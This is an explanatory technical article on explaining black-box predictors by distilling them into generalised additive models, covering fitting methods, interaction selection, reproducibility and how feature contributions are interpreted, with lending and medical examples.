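# Explaining black-box predictors by distilling them into generalised additive models

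## Black-box predictors, additive models and distillation

A black-box predictor is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. One way to explain it is to train a second model, in a form people can read, to reproduce its outputs. Researchers call this training distillation, the original model the teacher, and the readable model the student. When the student is a generalised additive model (GAM), each prediction is a constant plus one number per feature (a named input such as income or age). The explanation is the set of curves made by plotting each feature's number over that feature's range.

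The usual examples come from lending and medicine. A lender feeds an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a model that returns a probability of default. A hospital feeds a patient's age, temperature and blood results into a model that returns a pneumonia risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied the pneumonia case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In both settings, someone is accountable for the decision. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, ask how that person can trust a network's recommendation, or justify acting on it, without a satisfactory explanation of what led to it.

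Some models are opaque because they are secret. COMPAS, a score of the risk of reoffending that US criminal justice agencies have used, is proprietary, so Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, had to audit it without knowing what kind of model it was, which features it used or what data it was trained on. Other models can be inspected but are too large to understand. A neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units, fed the 46 features of the pneumonia data, contains about 287,000 adjustable numbers, and a doctor could read them all without learning why a particular patient scored high. Distillation can be used in both cases because it needs only a table of inputs with the teacher's output for each.

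Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, reserve "transparency" for models that people can inspect directly, such as GAMs. They use "explainability" for techniques that account for a model's predictions, typically after training and possibly from queries alone, and warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. A distilled GAM falls under both headings because it is a transparent student used to explain its teacher. Anyone can check what the student computes, but its curves may not hold for the teacher, and most of the difficulty of the method lies in establishing whether they do.

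### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. A refused loan applicant might learn that her debts raised her score a great deal and that her steady job lowered it a little. LIME, a widely used local method, fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour near one case. SHAP, another local method, divides one prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists debugging, risk assessment and decision support as the uses of local explanations.

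A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all the cases it might be given. For the lender's model, it would show how the score changes as debt rises from nothing to several times income, and whether it climbs steadily or jumps at some threshold. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, give two reasons for wanting one. Reading thousands of local explanations takes too much time, and those explanations may contradict each other when combined. They acknowledge that a global explanation is usually less accurate than a local one on any individual case, and offer theirs as a complement to local methods, useful for spotting trends, odd patterns in the training data and errors the model has learned.

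Global explanations vary in detail. Many methods give each feature a single importance score for the whole model. Such a score can show that age matters but, unlike a curve, it can't show whether risk rises with age, or at what ages.

### Generalised additive models

In a linear model each feature has one fixed weight, so that an extra year of age adds the same amount to the prediction at 30 as at 80. A GAM drops that restriction and keeps the addition. Its form is

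$$g(E[y]) = h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} h_i(x_i)$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $E[y]$ its expected value for a case with feature values $x_1, \dots, x_p$, and $h_0$ a constant. Each $h_i$ is a function of one feature alone, the shape function of that feature, and it may bend, jump or level off. Its value for a given case is the feature's contribution to that prediction. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, who introduced the class, standardised every function to have an average of zero. A contribution of +0.4 therefore means 0.4 more than the feature contributes on average.

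The link function $g$ sets the scale on which contributions add up. For a quantity such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour, $g$ can simply leave the expected value as it is. Probabilities need more care, since a sum of arbitrary numbers can fall below 0 or rise above 1. With a yes-or-no outcome, $E[y]$ is the probability $p$ of a yes, and the usual link is the log-odds:

$$g(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

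This quantity runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and equals 0 when $p$ is one half. The logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns a total $s$ on the log-odds scale back into a probability. (Some papers in this literature call $g$ itself the logistic function. The log-odds is its inverse.)

Suppose a loan model has a constant of −2 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 12% chance of default. An applicant's debts contribute +0.9, her income contributes −0.3 and her other features cancel out. The total is −1.4, or a chance of about 20%. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds for any applicant. The effect on the probability depends on where the applicant starts. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 2% chance only to about 4%. A curve in log-odds can therefore look steep in a region where the probability hardly changes.

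A GAM's curves provide both global and local explanations. The whole curves describe the model's overall behaviour, and one point on each curve gives the contributions to a single prediction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes these local explanations as exact, which is right for a GAM explaining its own predictions, because the constant and the contributions fully determine each one. When the GAM is a student distilled from a black-box teacher, its contributions explain the student exactly but the teacher only approximately.

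Hastie and Tibshirani estimated shape functions with a running-lines smoother, which fits a short straight line to the data points around each value, and mentioned splines as an alternative. Splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, became the classical choice, and the pair covered them in a 1987 technical report, *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*. A penalty on wiggliness controls how closely a spline follows the data, and under a heavy penalty the spline becomes a straight line.

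Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, built additive models from short decision trees. A tree on one feature cuts the feature's range into intervals and predicts a constant in each, so a sum of many such trees is a step function that can jump where the data jump. Boosting adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. In one example, they modelled the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, using 1,030 samples. The fitted curve for cement is nearly a straight line, but those for water and age bend sharply, so the slopes of a linear model would have misled anyone interpreting them.

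In a wider comparison, Lou and colleagues tested models on regression and classification tasks. With errors scaled so that the spline-based GAM scored 1, linear and logistic regression averaged 1.45, the best tree-based GAM 0.95, and random forests, which are large ensembles of trees that can combine features freely, 0.84. Most of the improvement over a linear model came from fitting a curve rather than a straight line to each feature. They attributed the remaining gap to interactions, which are effects that no sum of single-feature functions can express.

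*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a small number of pairwise terms $h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ to the additive model to capture interactions between features. The paper illustrates an interaction with the function $\log(x_1^2 x_3) + x_2 x_3$. For positive values the logarithm is additive, since it equals $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, but the product $x_2 x_3$ cannot be written as a sum of single-feature functions. A reader can still interpret a pairwise term by viewing it as a heat map with one feature along each axis.

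Finding the right pairs is the hard part, since 46 features already make 1,035 of them. Lou and colleagues' method, FAST, first fits the single-feature curves and then looks for pairs that reduce the remaining error. For each pair, it cuts each feature once, predicts the mean remaining error in each of the four resulting quadrants, and ranks the pair by how much error the best cuts remove. The resulting models performed close to the best unrestricted ones on many data sets, and sometimes better. Lou and colleagues suggest that complicated functions are hard to estimate from limited data, so the restriction reduces variance more than it increases bias. Researchers are still developing ways to choose pairs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models to do so.

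Papers call a GAM with pairwise terms a GA²M or an iGAM. The version most people now encounter is the explainable boosting machine. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents its first implementation, in the open-source Python package of the same name. An explainable boosting machine combines boosted short trees with automatic detection of pairs. It trains on one feature at a time, in steps so small that the order of the features does not matter (*Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis*, 2023).

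The choice among these variants can change the explanation. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different GAM algorithms can be equally accurate on the same data and still learn different or even contradictory curves. Anyone reading the curves as an explanation should therefore know which algorithm produced them.

### Distillation, from compression to explanation

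Researchers were imitating opaque models with readable ones before the practice was called distillation. In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks. They used each network to label examples and grew a tree that reproduced those labels, so that a person could follow a case from root to leaf.

Compression arrived a decade later, with the aim of making models smaller and faster rather than legible. In 2006 Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil sought the accuracy of large ensembles of models without the storage and computing time. They ran unlabelled examples through the ensemble, recorded its outputs and trained a small neural network to match them. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Caruana applied the idea to deep networks. They trained shallow "student" networks to match the raw scores that the deep "teacher" networks produced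 before converting them into probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the name distillation in 2015. They also softened the teacher's probabilities, so that the student could learn from the differences among answers to which the teacher gave low probabilities.

Distillation works because a teacher's outputs carry more information than the original labels. A loan record contains only a 0 or a 1 for default, while the teacher's output for the same loan might be 0.07 or 0.31, which shows how the loan's predicted risk compares with that of other loans.

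Compression and explanation place different requirements on the student, though. A compressed student succeeds if it is small, fast and about as accurate as its teacher. It doesn't have to be readable, and predicting better than the teacher is a bonus. An explanatory student has to be readable and has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If a hospital's network wrongly assigns low risk to some group of patients, a student that corrects the error is a better predictor but a worse explanation of the network. The literature therefore separates fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on data not used to train the student, from accuracy, which is how closely they match true outcomes. *$\phi$-Table* (2025), which places tree extraction, compression and additive students in a single tradition, defines the target as the behaviour of the fitted model, not the process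 that generated the data.

Until about 2017, most students trained to explain a black box were trees or rules. Work on additive students also drew on the statistician Giles Hooker, who had used numerical methods to break prediction functions into sums of simpler ones. That calculation can take too much computation to be practical. Sarah Tan worked with Hooker and with Caruana, who had helped to develop both compression and tree-based GAMs. Instead of doing the calculation, they labelled a data set with the teacher's outputs and fitted a GAM to the labels. Tan and colleagues had already used this method in their 2017 audit, where they trained one GAM on a black box's risk scores and another on the true outcomes, then compared the curves. They did this for two policing scores, a Lending Club loan score and COMPAS.

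A more general test followed in January 2018, in the first version of the report on neural networks. The teachers were networks with up to three hidden layers, and the students were GAMs with pairwise terms. Ordinary boosted trees, which combine features freely but are hard to read, were also trained as students for comparison. On income data, a yes-or-no task, the GAM's typical distance from the teacher's outputs was 0.32 for one class and 0.40 for the other, about the same as for the boosted trees. On bicycle rentals, the distance was 0.58 for the GAM and 0.40 for the boosted trees, and on store sales it was 0.70 and 0.46. Tan and colleagues called the results "not conclusive thus far", since the additive students could replace their teachers on some classification tasks but not yet on regression, the prediction of quantities.

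In later versions of the report, Tan and colleagues compared the student with other global explanations of the same network, rather than asking whether it could replace the teacher. The additive students had the highest fidelity on all five data sets. But in the fullest version, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), which draws on work as late as 2021, the student is still less accurate than the teacher on regression. On bicycle rentals, the teacher's error against the true counts is 0.38, while the student's is 0.98 with single-feature curves and 0.60 when pairwise terms are added.

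The classification results are more mixed than the January 2018 verdict implied. Tan and colleagues score them by AUC, the percentage of times a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The student loses nothing on the pneumonia data, where it scores 82.24 and the teacher 82.18, or on a set of credit records, where it scores 79.42 and the teacher 79.37. On a third classification set, Magic, the student scores only 90.75 against the teacher's 94.06, and adding pairwise terms does not help. Whether an additive student is good enough therefore depends less on the type of task than on how well a sum of curves can reproduce the particular teacher's behaviour.

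## Training an additive student on a teacher's outputs

To train an additive student, an analyst assembles a table of inputs, records the teacher's output for each row, and fits a GAM to those outputs as if they were true outcomes. The teacher processes the table only once, which Tan and colleagues count among the method's advantages. By contrast, partial dependence, an older way of drawing one curve per feature, sets a feature to one value in every row, averages the teacher's outputs, and repeats this for every value on the curve. With 10,000 rows, 46 features and 50 values per feature, it needs 23 million teacher outputs, compared with 10,000 for distillation.

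### Inputs and targets

The simplest inputs for training the student are the teacher's own training data with the outcomes removed. New rows also work because the teacher supplies the targets, so a hospital can use the records of patients whose outcomes it never learned. New rows may even be better if the teacher has partly memorised its training data. Its outputs on that data are then closer to the true outcomes than its outputs on new cases, and a student trained only on that data will miss how the teacher treats new cases.

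An analyst with too few real rows can generate synthetic ones. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, sample every feature uniformly over its range. They find that this works for up to about 20 continuous features and expect it to become inefficient beyond that. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, stay closer to the real data by drawing continuous features from a smoothed version of the observed distribution and flipping each yes-or-no feature with probability 0.1.

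The choice of rows affects the explanation, because the student minimises its average error over them. Uniform sampling produces many rows that no lender will ever see, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The teacher still returns a prediction for each of these rows, and fitting those predictions changes the student's curves.

The next choice is the scale of the targets. Tan and colleagues use the teacher's raw output when it predicts a quantity and its log-odds when it classifies. For a neural network, the log-odds are the score it computes just before converting to a probability. A proprietary risk score may need recalibrating first, since equal steps in the score may not correspond to equal steps in log-odds.

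Training the student on yes-or-no labels would discard most of the information in the teacher's outputs. Suppose a lender's model gives its applicants default risks between 1% and 40%. With a cut-off at 50%, every label is "no", and a student trained on the labels learns a constant. The log-odds for the same applicants run from −4.6 to −0.4, and every difference among them carries information about the curves. Even when the labels are mixed, they show only which side of the cut-off each case falls on, so cases at 51% and 99% get the same label although their log-odds are 0.04 and 4.6.

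Probabilities keep those differences but suit an additive model less well than log-odds do. A teacher whose features add up exactly in log-odds will appear to have interactions on the probability scale, because the effect of each feature's contribution then depends on the starting risk. A student fitted to log-odds also puts as much weight on distinctions among very safe cases as on distinctions in the middle, since the step from 0.1% to 1% is 2.3 in log-odds, the same as the step from 50% to 91%. That is useful if the teacher ranks patients by a small risk of death, and less so if nobody will act on differences below 1%. A random forest can also return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to substitute a nearby value, and that value influences the fit.

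With $T$ rows, and $F(x^t)$ for the teacher's output on row $t$, the student's constant and shape functions are those that minimise the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t)-h_0-\sum_{i=1}^{p}h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2$$

The true outcomes do not appear in this formula. After training, the analyst compares the student with the teacher on rows not used for fitting or tuning. The student can overfit even though most teachers always return the same output for the same input. An additive student cannot reproduce the teacher's interactions, so they act much like random noise during fitting. If the curves are flexible and there are few rows, the student will fit interactions that happened to line up with one feature in that sample.

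### Fitting the curves

Tan and colleagues train two kinds of student, one with splines and one with trees. Each spline consists of cubic pieces that join so smoothly that the curve, its slope and its rate of bending are all continuous. The fitting procedure adds the penalty on wiggliness to the squared error and minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t)-h_0-\sum_{i}h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2+\sum_{i}\lambda_i\int h_i''(u)^2\,du$$

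The second derivative $h_i''$ measures how sharply a curve bends, and the smoothing parameter $\lambda_i$ controls how heavily the fit is penalised for bending. The software represents each curve as a weighted sum of fixed, simple functions. For given values of $\lambda_i$, the best weights are the solution to a set of linear equations. Tan and colleagues use the R package mgcv and choose the smoothing parameters by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking the error on the rest.

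Cyclic boosting builds the tree-based student's shape functions gradually. The student's constant starts at the average of the teacher's outputs, and every shape function starts at zero. The algorithm takes the first feature and computes the residuals, which are the teacher's outputs minus the student's current predictions. It fits a short tree to those residuals using that feature alone, shrinks the tree's values by a small factor such as 0.1, and adds them to the feature's shape function. It then does the same for each remaining feature, recomputing the residuals before each one, and usually repeats the cycle for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Training ends when the error on held-out rows stops falling. Because small changes in the rows can change a single tree considerably, Tan and colleagues also use bagging, which fits trees to many random resamples of the rows and averages them.

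The spline and tree students gave nearly the same results when Tan and colleagues distilled neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The typical distance from the teacher's output was 0.92 for both on bicycle rentals and 0.35 for both on pneumonia risk. On the Lending Club loan score, it was 1.71 for splines and 1.74 for trees. But the tree-based curves are more jagged, especially where data are sparse. An analyst who sees a small step in a tree-based curve can fit the spline version to check whether the step comes from the teacher, although a spline may also smooth away a real step.

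### An example with four cases

Suppose a teacher takes two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose four combinations are equally frequent. The table shows the teacher's outputs and the predictions of the best additive student.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Teacher | Student | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

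The student's constant is the teacher's average output, 2. The teacher's output averages 0.5 when $x_1$ is 0 and 3.5 when it is 1, so the contributions of $x_1$ are −1.5 and +1.5. For $x_2$ the averages are 1 and 3, so the contributions are −1 and +1. The student therefore predicts 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 for (1,1).

Cyclic boosting reaches the same answer in small steps. With the constant at 2, the residuals are −2, −1, 0 and 3. A tree on $x_1$ predicts the average residual on each side of its split, −1.5 and +1.5, and with a shrinkage factor of 0.1 the shape function for $x_1$ moves to −0.15 and +0.15. A tree on $x_2$ then predicts −1 and +1, and its shape function moves to −0.1 and +0.1. Each further round moves both functions a tenth of the remaining distance to their final values. After 50 rounds the contributions of $x_1$ are about −1.49 and +1.49.

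Further training cannot remove the last residuals of 0.5 and −0.5. They average zero at each value of $x_1$ and at each value of $x_2$, so a tree on either feature alone cannot reduce them. They are the part of the interaction that the student cannot represent. In the teacher, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 when $x_2$ is 0 and 4 when $x_2$ is 1. The student must add the same amount in both cases, and the best fit is 3. Tan and colleagues say that, in general, the shape functions absorb as much of an interaction as a sum of curves can approximate, and the rest remains as a residual. Someone who saw only the student's curves would not know that the effect of $x_1$ doubles when $x_2$ changes from 0 to 1.

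### Choosing pairwise terms

Adding a pairwise term with the values 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 would make this student match the teacher exactly. Two features form only one pair, but with more features the analyst has to choose which pairs to include, because each pairwise term is another heat map to read.

FAST, the heuristic that Lou and colleagues introduced for ordinary GAMs, works unchanged for students because it needs only the residuals of the additive fit. In the four-case example, its four quadrants are the four cases, so it would show that the pair accounts for all the remaining error. Cutting each continuous feature only once is quick but crude. It can miss an interaction that changes sign several times across a feature's range, because positive and negative residuals cancel within each quadrant. FAST also considers only pairs, so it misses effects that require three features together.

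*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, from April 2026, proposes a different source of candidate interactions. Its method, TabDistill, starts with a tabular foundation model, a large network that has trained on many data tables and can predict on a new one without further training. The experiments mainly use TabPFN, whose training tables were all synthetic. For each row of the new table, an algorithm called SPEX hides different subsets of the features from the model and records how its prediction changes. It then fits a formula with few terms to those changes to identify groups of features that act jointly. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across the rows and adds the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine as extra terms.

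The boosting machine then trains on the true outcomes. TabDistill therefore takes only the choice of terms from the foundation model, TabPFN, and the finished GAM doesn't explain that model. To explain a particular teacher, an analyst could run the same search on it, since SPEX needs only its predictions, and then fit a GAM with the chosen terms to those predictions.

The evaluation covered 79 small datasets, 35 for regression and 44 for classification, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. It ranked nine methods of selecting one to eight interactions by how well the resulting GAM predicted. On regression, TabDistill's average rank was 3.52, against 4.64 for FAST and 5.16 for RuleFit, which takes its interactions from a random forest. On classification, the ranks were 3.05, 3.81 and 4.31, respectively. TabDistill's lead was clearest when the GAM could include only a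 few interactions, and the choice of method mattered less as that number grew.

Average ranks do not show how much the methods differ in accuracy, however, and seven of the nine methods ranked were versions of TabDistill with different formulas for scoring interactions. Datasets with fewer than 10 features have at most 36 pairs, so these tests provide little evidence about the harder search in a table as wide as the pneumonia data. Consistency may matter more for explanation. When the methods selected eight interactions from 200 samples instead of 500, TabDistill kept 82% of its choices and FAST kept 55%. TabDistill may also select groups of three features, which can improve predictions but cannot be shown on a single heat map.

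### Explaining a forest without its data

*GAM Forest Explanation* (Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor, such as a certification authority, who receives a forest of decision trees but not the data used to train it. The paper's method, GEF, builds both the student and its training inputs from the forest. GEF is less general than ordinary distillation because it requires access to every split in every tree, but the splits provide information that outputs alone would not.

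Each split in the forest compares a feature with a threshold. GEF first adds up how much each feature's splits reduced the error during training, and keeps the features with the largest totals. It then uses the thresholds to decide which values to sample. A forest places many thresholds where its output changes quickly, so sampling more densely there gives the student more detail in those regions. The best of five sampling schemes sorts a feature's thresholds, cuts the list into groups of equal size, and uses the average of each group as a possible value. GEF draws each feature independently, labels 100,000 such rows with the forest's output, and fits penalised splines to them.

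On a synthetic problem with five features and no interactions, the student reproduced 98.6% of the variance in the forest's outputs. When the problem included three interactions and the student had three pairwise terms to capture them, it reproduced 93.8%. The curves matched the known functions well except near the ends of each feature's range, where the forest has few thresholds and GEF takes few samples. On a dataset of superconducting materials with 81 features, a student with seven curves had an error within about 5% of the lowest that Lucchese and colleagues obtained with more terms. Adding eight pairwise terms to the seven curves reduced the error by only 2%.

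GEF was much less successful at finding interactions. Lucchese and colleagues tested four ways of ranking pairs, including one that counts how often two features occur on the same path through a tree. They built 120 versions of the synthetic problem, each with a different set of three true interactions among the ten possible pairs, and scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when the three true pairs come first. The four methods averaged between 0.445 and 0.463. A random ordering averages 0.45, so none did noticeably better than chance.

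The independent sampling also limits what we can conclude from the fidelity figures. Features in the synthetic problems were independent too, so GEF's sampled rows resembled the original data. When features are correlated, as income and credit limit are, GEF fits its curves partly to combinations that were absent from the forest's training data.

### Solving for all the curves at once

Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) present *midr*, an R package that replaces gradual fitting with a single least-squares problem. They call the underlying method Maximum Interpretation Decomposition because it looks for the sum of low-order terms that leaves the least of the teacher's variation unexplained. The method minimises the same squared error between teacher and student, but the package represents the curves differently and imposes different conditions on them.

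midr represents each feature's effect as either a step function over intervals of the feature's range or a series of straight lines joining knots along it. With 25 intervals or knots, a curve is defined by 25 unknown numbers. A pairwise term is a grid of unknown numbers, one for each combination of positions on the two features. Every prediction is a linear combination of these unknowns, so standard matrix methods can find the values that minimise the squared error.

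Without further conditions the solution would not be unique, because adding 1 to every point of one curve and subtracting 1 from every point of another leaves all predictions unchanged. The package therefore requires each curve to average zero over the data. It also requires each pairwise term to average zero along every row and every column of its grid, so that the term contains no part of a single feature's effect. The values 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 from the four-case example satisfy this. If several solutions still fit equally well, midr can select the one with the smallest sum of squared contributions.

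Asashiba and colleagues illustrate the package with a small neural network trained on 2,000 rows of a standard test problem with ten features. The student has ten curves and all 45 possible pairwise terms. It leaves 0.12% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained on the training rows and 0.53%, more than four times as much, on 2,000 new rows. Asashiba and colleagues warn that a close match on the training rows does not guarantee one on new cases.

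Including every pair of features means the analyst does not have to choose which pairs to include, but it makes the model slower to fit and harder to read. With 10,000 rows and 16 features, using 25 numbers per curve and a 5-by-5 grid per pair, there are 3,400 unknowns. One common algorithm took about 50 seconds to solve for them. A faster one took under 18 seconds but cannot detect when the solution is not unique. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of features. Sixteen features already produce 120 heat maps, which are too many to study, so a reader still has to rank the terms by size and look at the largest.

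### How many samples make a student reproducible

An analyst who draws a second synthetic sample may get a different student, even though the teacher has not changed. Zhou and colleagues call this Monte Carlo variability. Generating synthetic rows takes only computing time, so the analyst can reduce this variability by drawing more, and Zhou and colleagues' method estimates how many are enough.

It begins with a large collection of candidate students, grouped by structure. For decision trees, two candidates share a structure if they split on the same features in the same places in the tree, whatever the exact thresholds. The method keeps the best candidate from each group and compares them on $n$ rows labelled by the teacher. Suppose the overall winner beats a rival by a gap $d$ in average loss, where the loss measures disagreement with the teacher. The gap is an average over $n$ random rows,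 so by the central limit theorem it varies from sample to sample in an approximately normal way, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance, from row to row, of the difference between the two candidates' losses. A fresh sample would vary by the same amount, which makes the variance of the change between the two samples $2\sigma^2/n$. The probability that the rival wins next time is then

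$$P\left(Z>\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. To keep this below a tolerance $\alpha$, the analyst needs

$$n>\frac{2Z_\alpha^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the value that $Z$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ = 5% it is 1.645. If the gap is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, about 2,200 rows suffice. If the gap is half as large, it takes four times as many.

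The method usually has many rivals to consider, so it adds up their probabilities of winning and requires the total to be below $\alpha$. If the total is too high, it calculates a larger sample size, draws a new sample, generates new candidates and tests again. It stops when the test succeeds or the sample reaches a maximum size, which Zhou and colleagues set at 100,000 rows.

The method was tested on random forests trained on two breast-cancer datasets, with three kinds of student: decision trees, falling rule lists (if-then rules ordered from highest to lowest risk) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Each distillation was repeated 100 times with the same teacher. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared.

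| Student | Dataset | With 1,000 rows | With the sample size chosen by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Mammographic Mass | 44% | 100% |
| Decision tree | Breast Cancer | 11% | 94% |
| Rule list | Mammographic Mass | 21% | 94% |
| Rule list | Breast Cancer | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | Mammographic Mass | 66% | 83% |
| Formula | Breast Cancer | 48% | 95% |

On the mammography data, the rule list that dominated with more rows appeared in only 19% of the runs with 1,000 rows, and two other lists appeared more often. An analyst who distilled once with 1,000 rows would probably have presented a different explanation.

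The method works less well when the students are complex. Trees three levels deep became stable, but on the Breast Cancer data trees seven levels deep did not, because so many structures performed almost equally well that separating them would have taken an impractical number of rows. Such ties are a problem if the aim is to tell a doctor which features the teacher relies on, because two equally faithful trees can use different features, and no sample size will resolve that. Lu and Lee regard the ties as harmless because either split is a reasonable choice, which is true if the aim is only to predict the teacher's output.

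Zhou and colleagues did not test GAMs, which should be more stable than trees. Each split in a tree depends on the splits above it, and Lu and Lee show how a small uncertainty at the top can grow on the way down. They counter this by repeating each split about 100 times on fresh samples and keeping the most common result. A GAM's single-feature curves have no such hierarchy, so a new sample shifts them slightly without changing the model's structure. A new sample can change which pairwise terms are included, however, and the same test could be applied to them by treating each set of chosen pairs as a structure.

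More synthetic rows can only reduce uncertainty about how a given teacher behaves. If the lender retrained its model on another year's loans, the teacher would change, and so would the student's curves. Zhou and colleagues do not address this variation. An analyst could estimate it by retraining the teacher on many resamples of the original data, but they caution that this may take too much computation and still misjudge the uncertainty.

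## What a feature's contribution means

An additive student's prediction is a sum, so finding one feature's contribution takes no further calculation. The contribution is the height of that feature's curve at the applicant's value. In an explainable boosting machine, finding this height is a table lookup. *EBM Internals*, in InterpretML's documentation, describes a continuous feature cut at 7.5 and 8.5. The model stores one score for each of the three bins, and those scores are the heights of the plotted curve.

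A decision tree has no such terms. Each leaf holds one number, and nothing on the path to it divides that number among the features. Tan and colleagues count having separate terms as an advantage of additive students. An analyst can divide a leaf's number by recording how much the average output changes at each split, but the result depends on the order of the splits. For example, the four-case teacher of the previous section outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5 for the cases (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with an average of 2. A tree can reproduce it perfectly by splitting on either feature first. If it splits on $x_1$ first, the average for the case (1,1) goes from 2 to 3.5 and then to 5, which credits each feature with 1.5. If it splits on $x_2$ first, the average goes from 2 to 3 and then to 5, which credits $x_2$ with 1 and $x_1$ with 2.

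### Centring

Since a constant can move between curves without changing any prediction, the height of a curve means nothing until someone fixes where zero is. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, note that this freedom has led to models whose explanations differ merely because training started from different initial values. The usual remedy is to centre each curve at an average of zero, moving the difference into the constant. (Centring does not settle how correlated features share an effect, which the next section takes up.)

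After centring, a contribution compares a case with the average case. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to the log-odds of default for each year of age. Before centring, age contributes +0.8 for an applicant aged 40, compared with an applicant aged 0. If the average applicant is 45, the centred contribution is −0.1. The centred contribution is more useful to a lender because no real applicant is aged 0.

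A contribution of zero therefore means that the feature's effect for this applicant equals its average effect over all applicants, not that the student doesn't use the feature. Centring also makes every feature's contributions average to zero, so that average can't measure a feature's overall importance. Zhang and colleagues describe two measures that avoid this problem: the average size of the contributions regardless of sign, and their variance.

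### A loan in log-odds

Consider a student with three features, distilled from a lender's black-box model. The table builds up its prediction for one applicant.

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Income | −0.4 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| Past defaults | +1.1 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Age | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

Her past defaults raise the prediction by 1.1 more than applicants' past defaults do on average, and her income lowers it by 0.4. A waterfall plot, which Asashiba and colleagues include in their package, shows such contributions as bars, each starting where the previous one ends.

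The contributions have fixed sizes only in log-odds. Adding 1.1 to a log-odds of −2.0 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.29, but adding it to −4.0 raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.05. Even for this one applicant, the effect in percentage points depends on the order of the rows. Past defaults add 13 points in the table's order, 17 if they come straight after the constant and 15 if they come last. Anyone reporting contributions in percentage points has to choose an order or a starting point, and should state which.

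The constant is the average of the teacher's log-odds, so the corresponding probability of 0.12 is generally not the average risk. For example, two applicants with log-odds of −4 and 0 have average log-odds of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12, but their probabilities, 0.02 and 0.50, average 0.26.

The choice of comparison group can change a contribution's sign. Suppose the lender recentres the income curve on applicants for large mortgages, whose income contributions average −0.5 on the old scale. Her income contribution changes from −0.4 to +0.1, because her income lowers the predicted risk by less than theirs does on average. The constant falls to −2.5 and the total stays at −1.1. The difference between two applicants' contributions on the same curve doesn't change either, so it is safer to quote than the contributions themselves.

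Now suppose that the teacher's output for this applicant is −0.8, a probability of 0.31. The contributions sum to the student's prediction of −1.1, and the remaining 0.3 belongs to no feature. It may come from an interaction that a sum of curves cannot express, or from a bend that the student smoothed away. If the lender refuses anyone above 30%, this applicant is refused on the teacher's prediction but would be accepted on the student's, so the staircase does not explain the actual decision. An analyst who can query the teacher can calculate the gap between the two models for every case and show it as a separate bar. Spreading the gap over income, defaults and age would make the explanation look complete, but there would be no basis for the division.

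### Partial dependence and Shapley values

Partial dependence and Shapley values also give each feature a number, but they calculate it from the teacher directly, without training a student. The partial dependence of feature $i$ at a value $z$ is the teacher's average output when every row has that value:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(z)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F(x_1^t,\dots,x_{i-1}^t,\,z,\,x_{i+1}^t,\dots,x_p^t)$$

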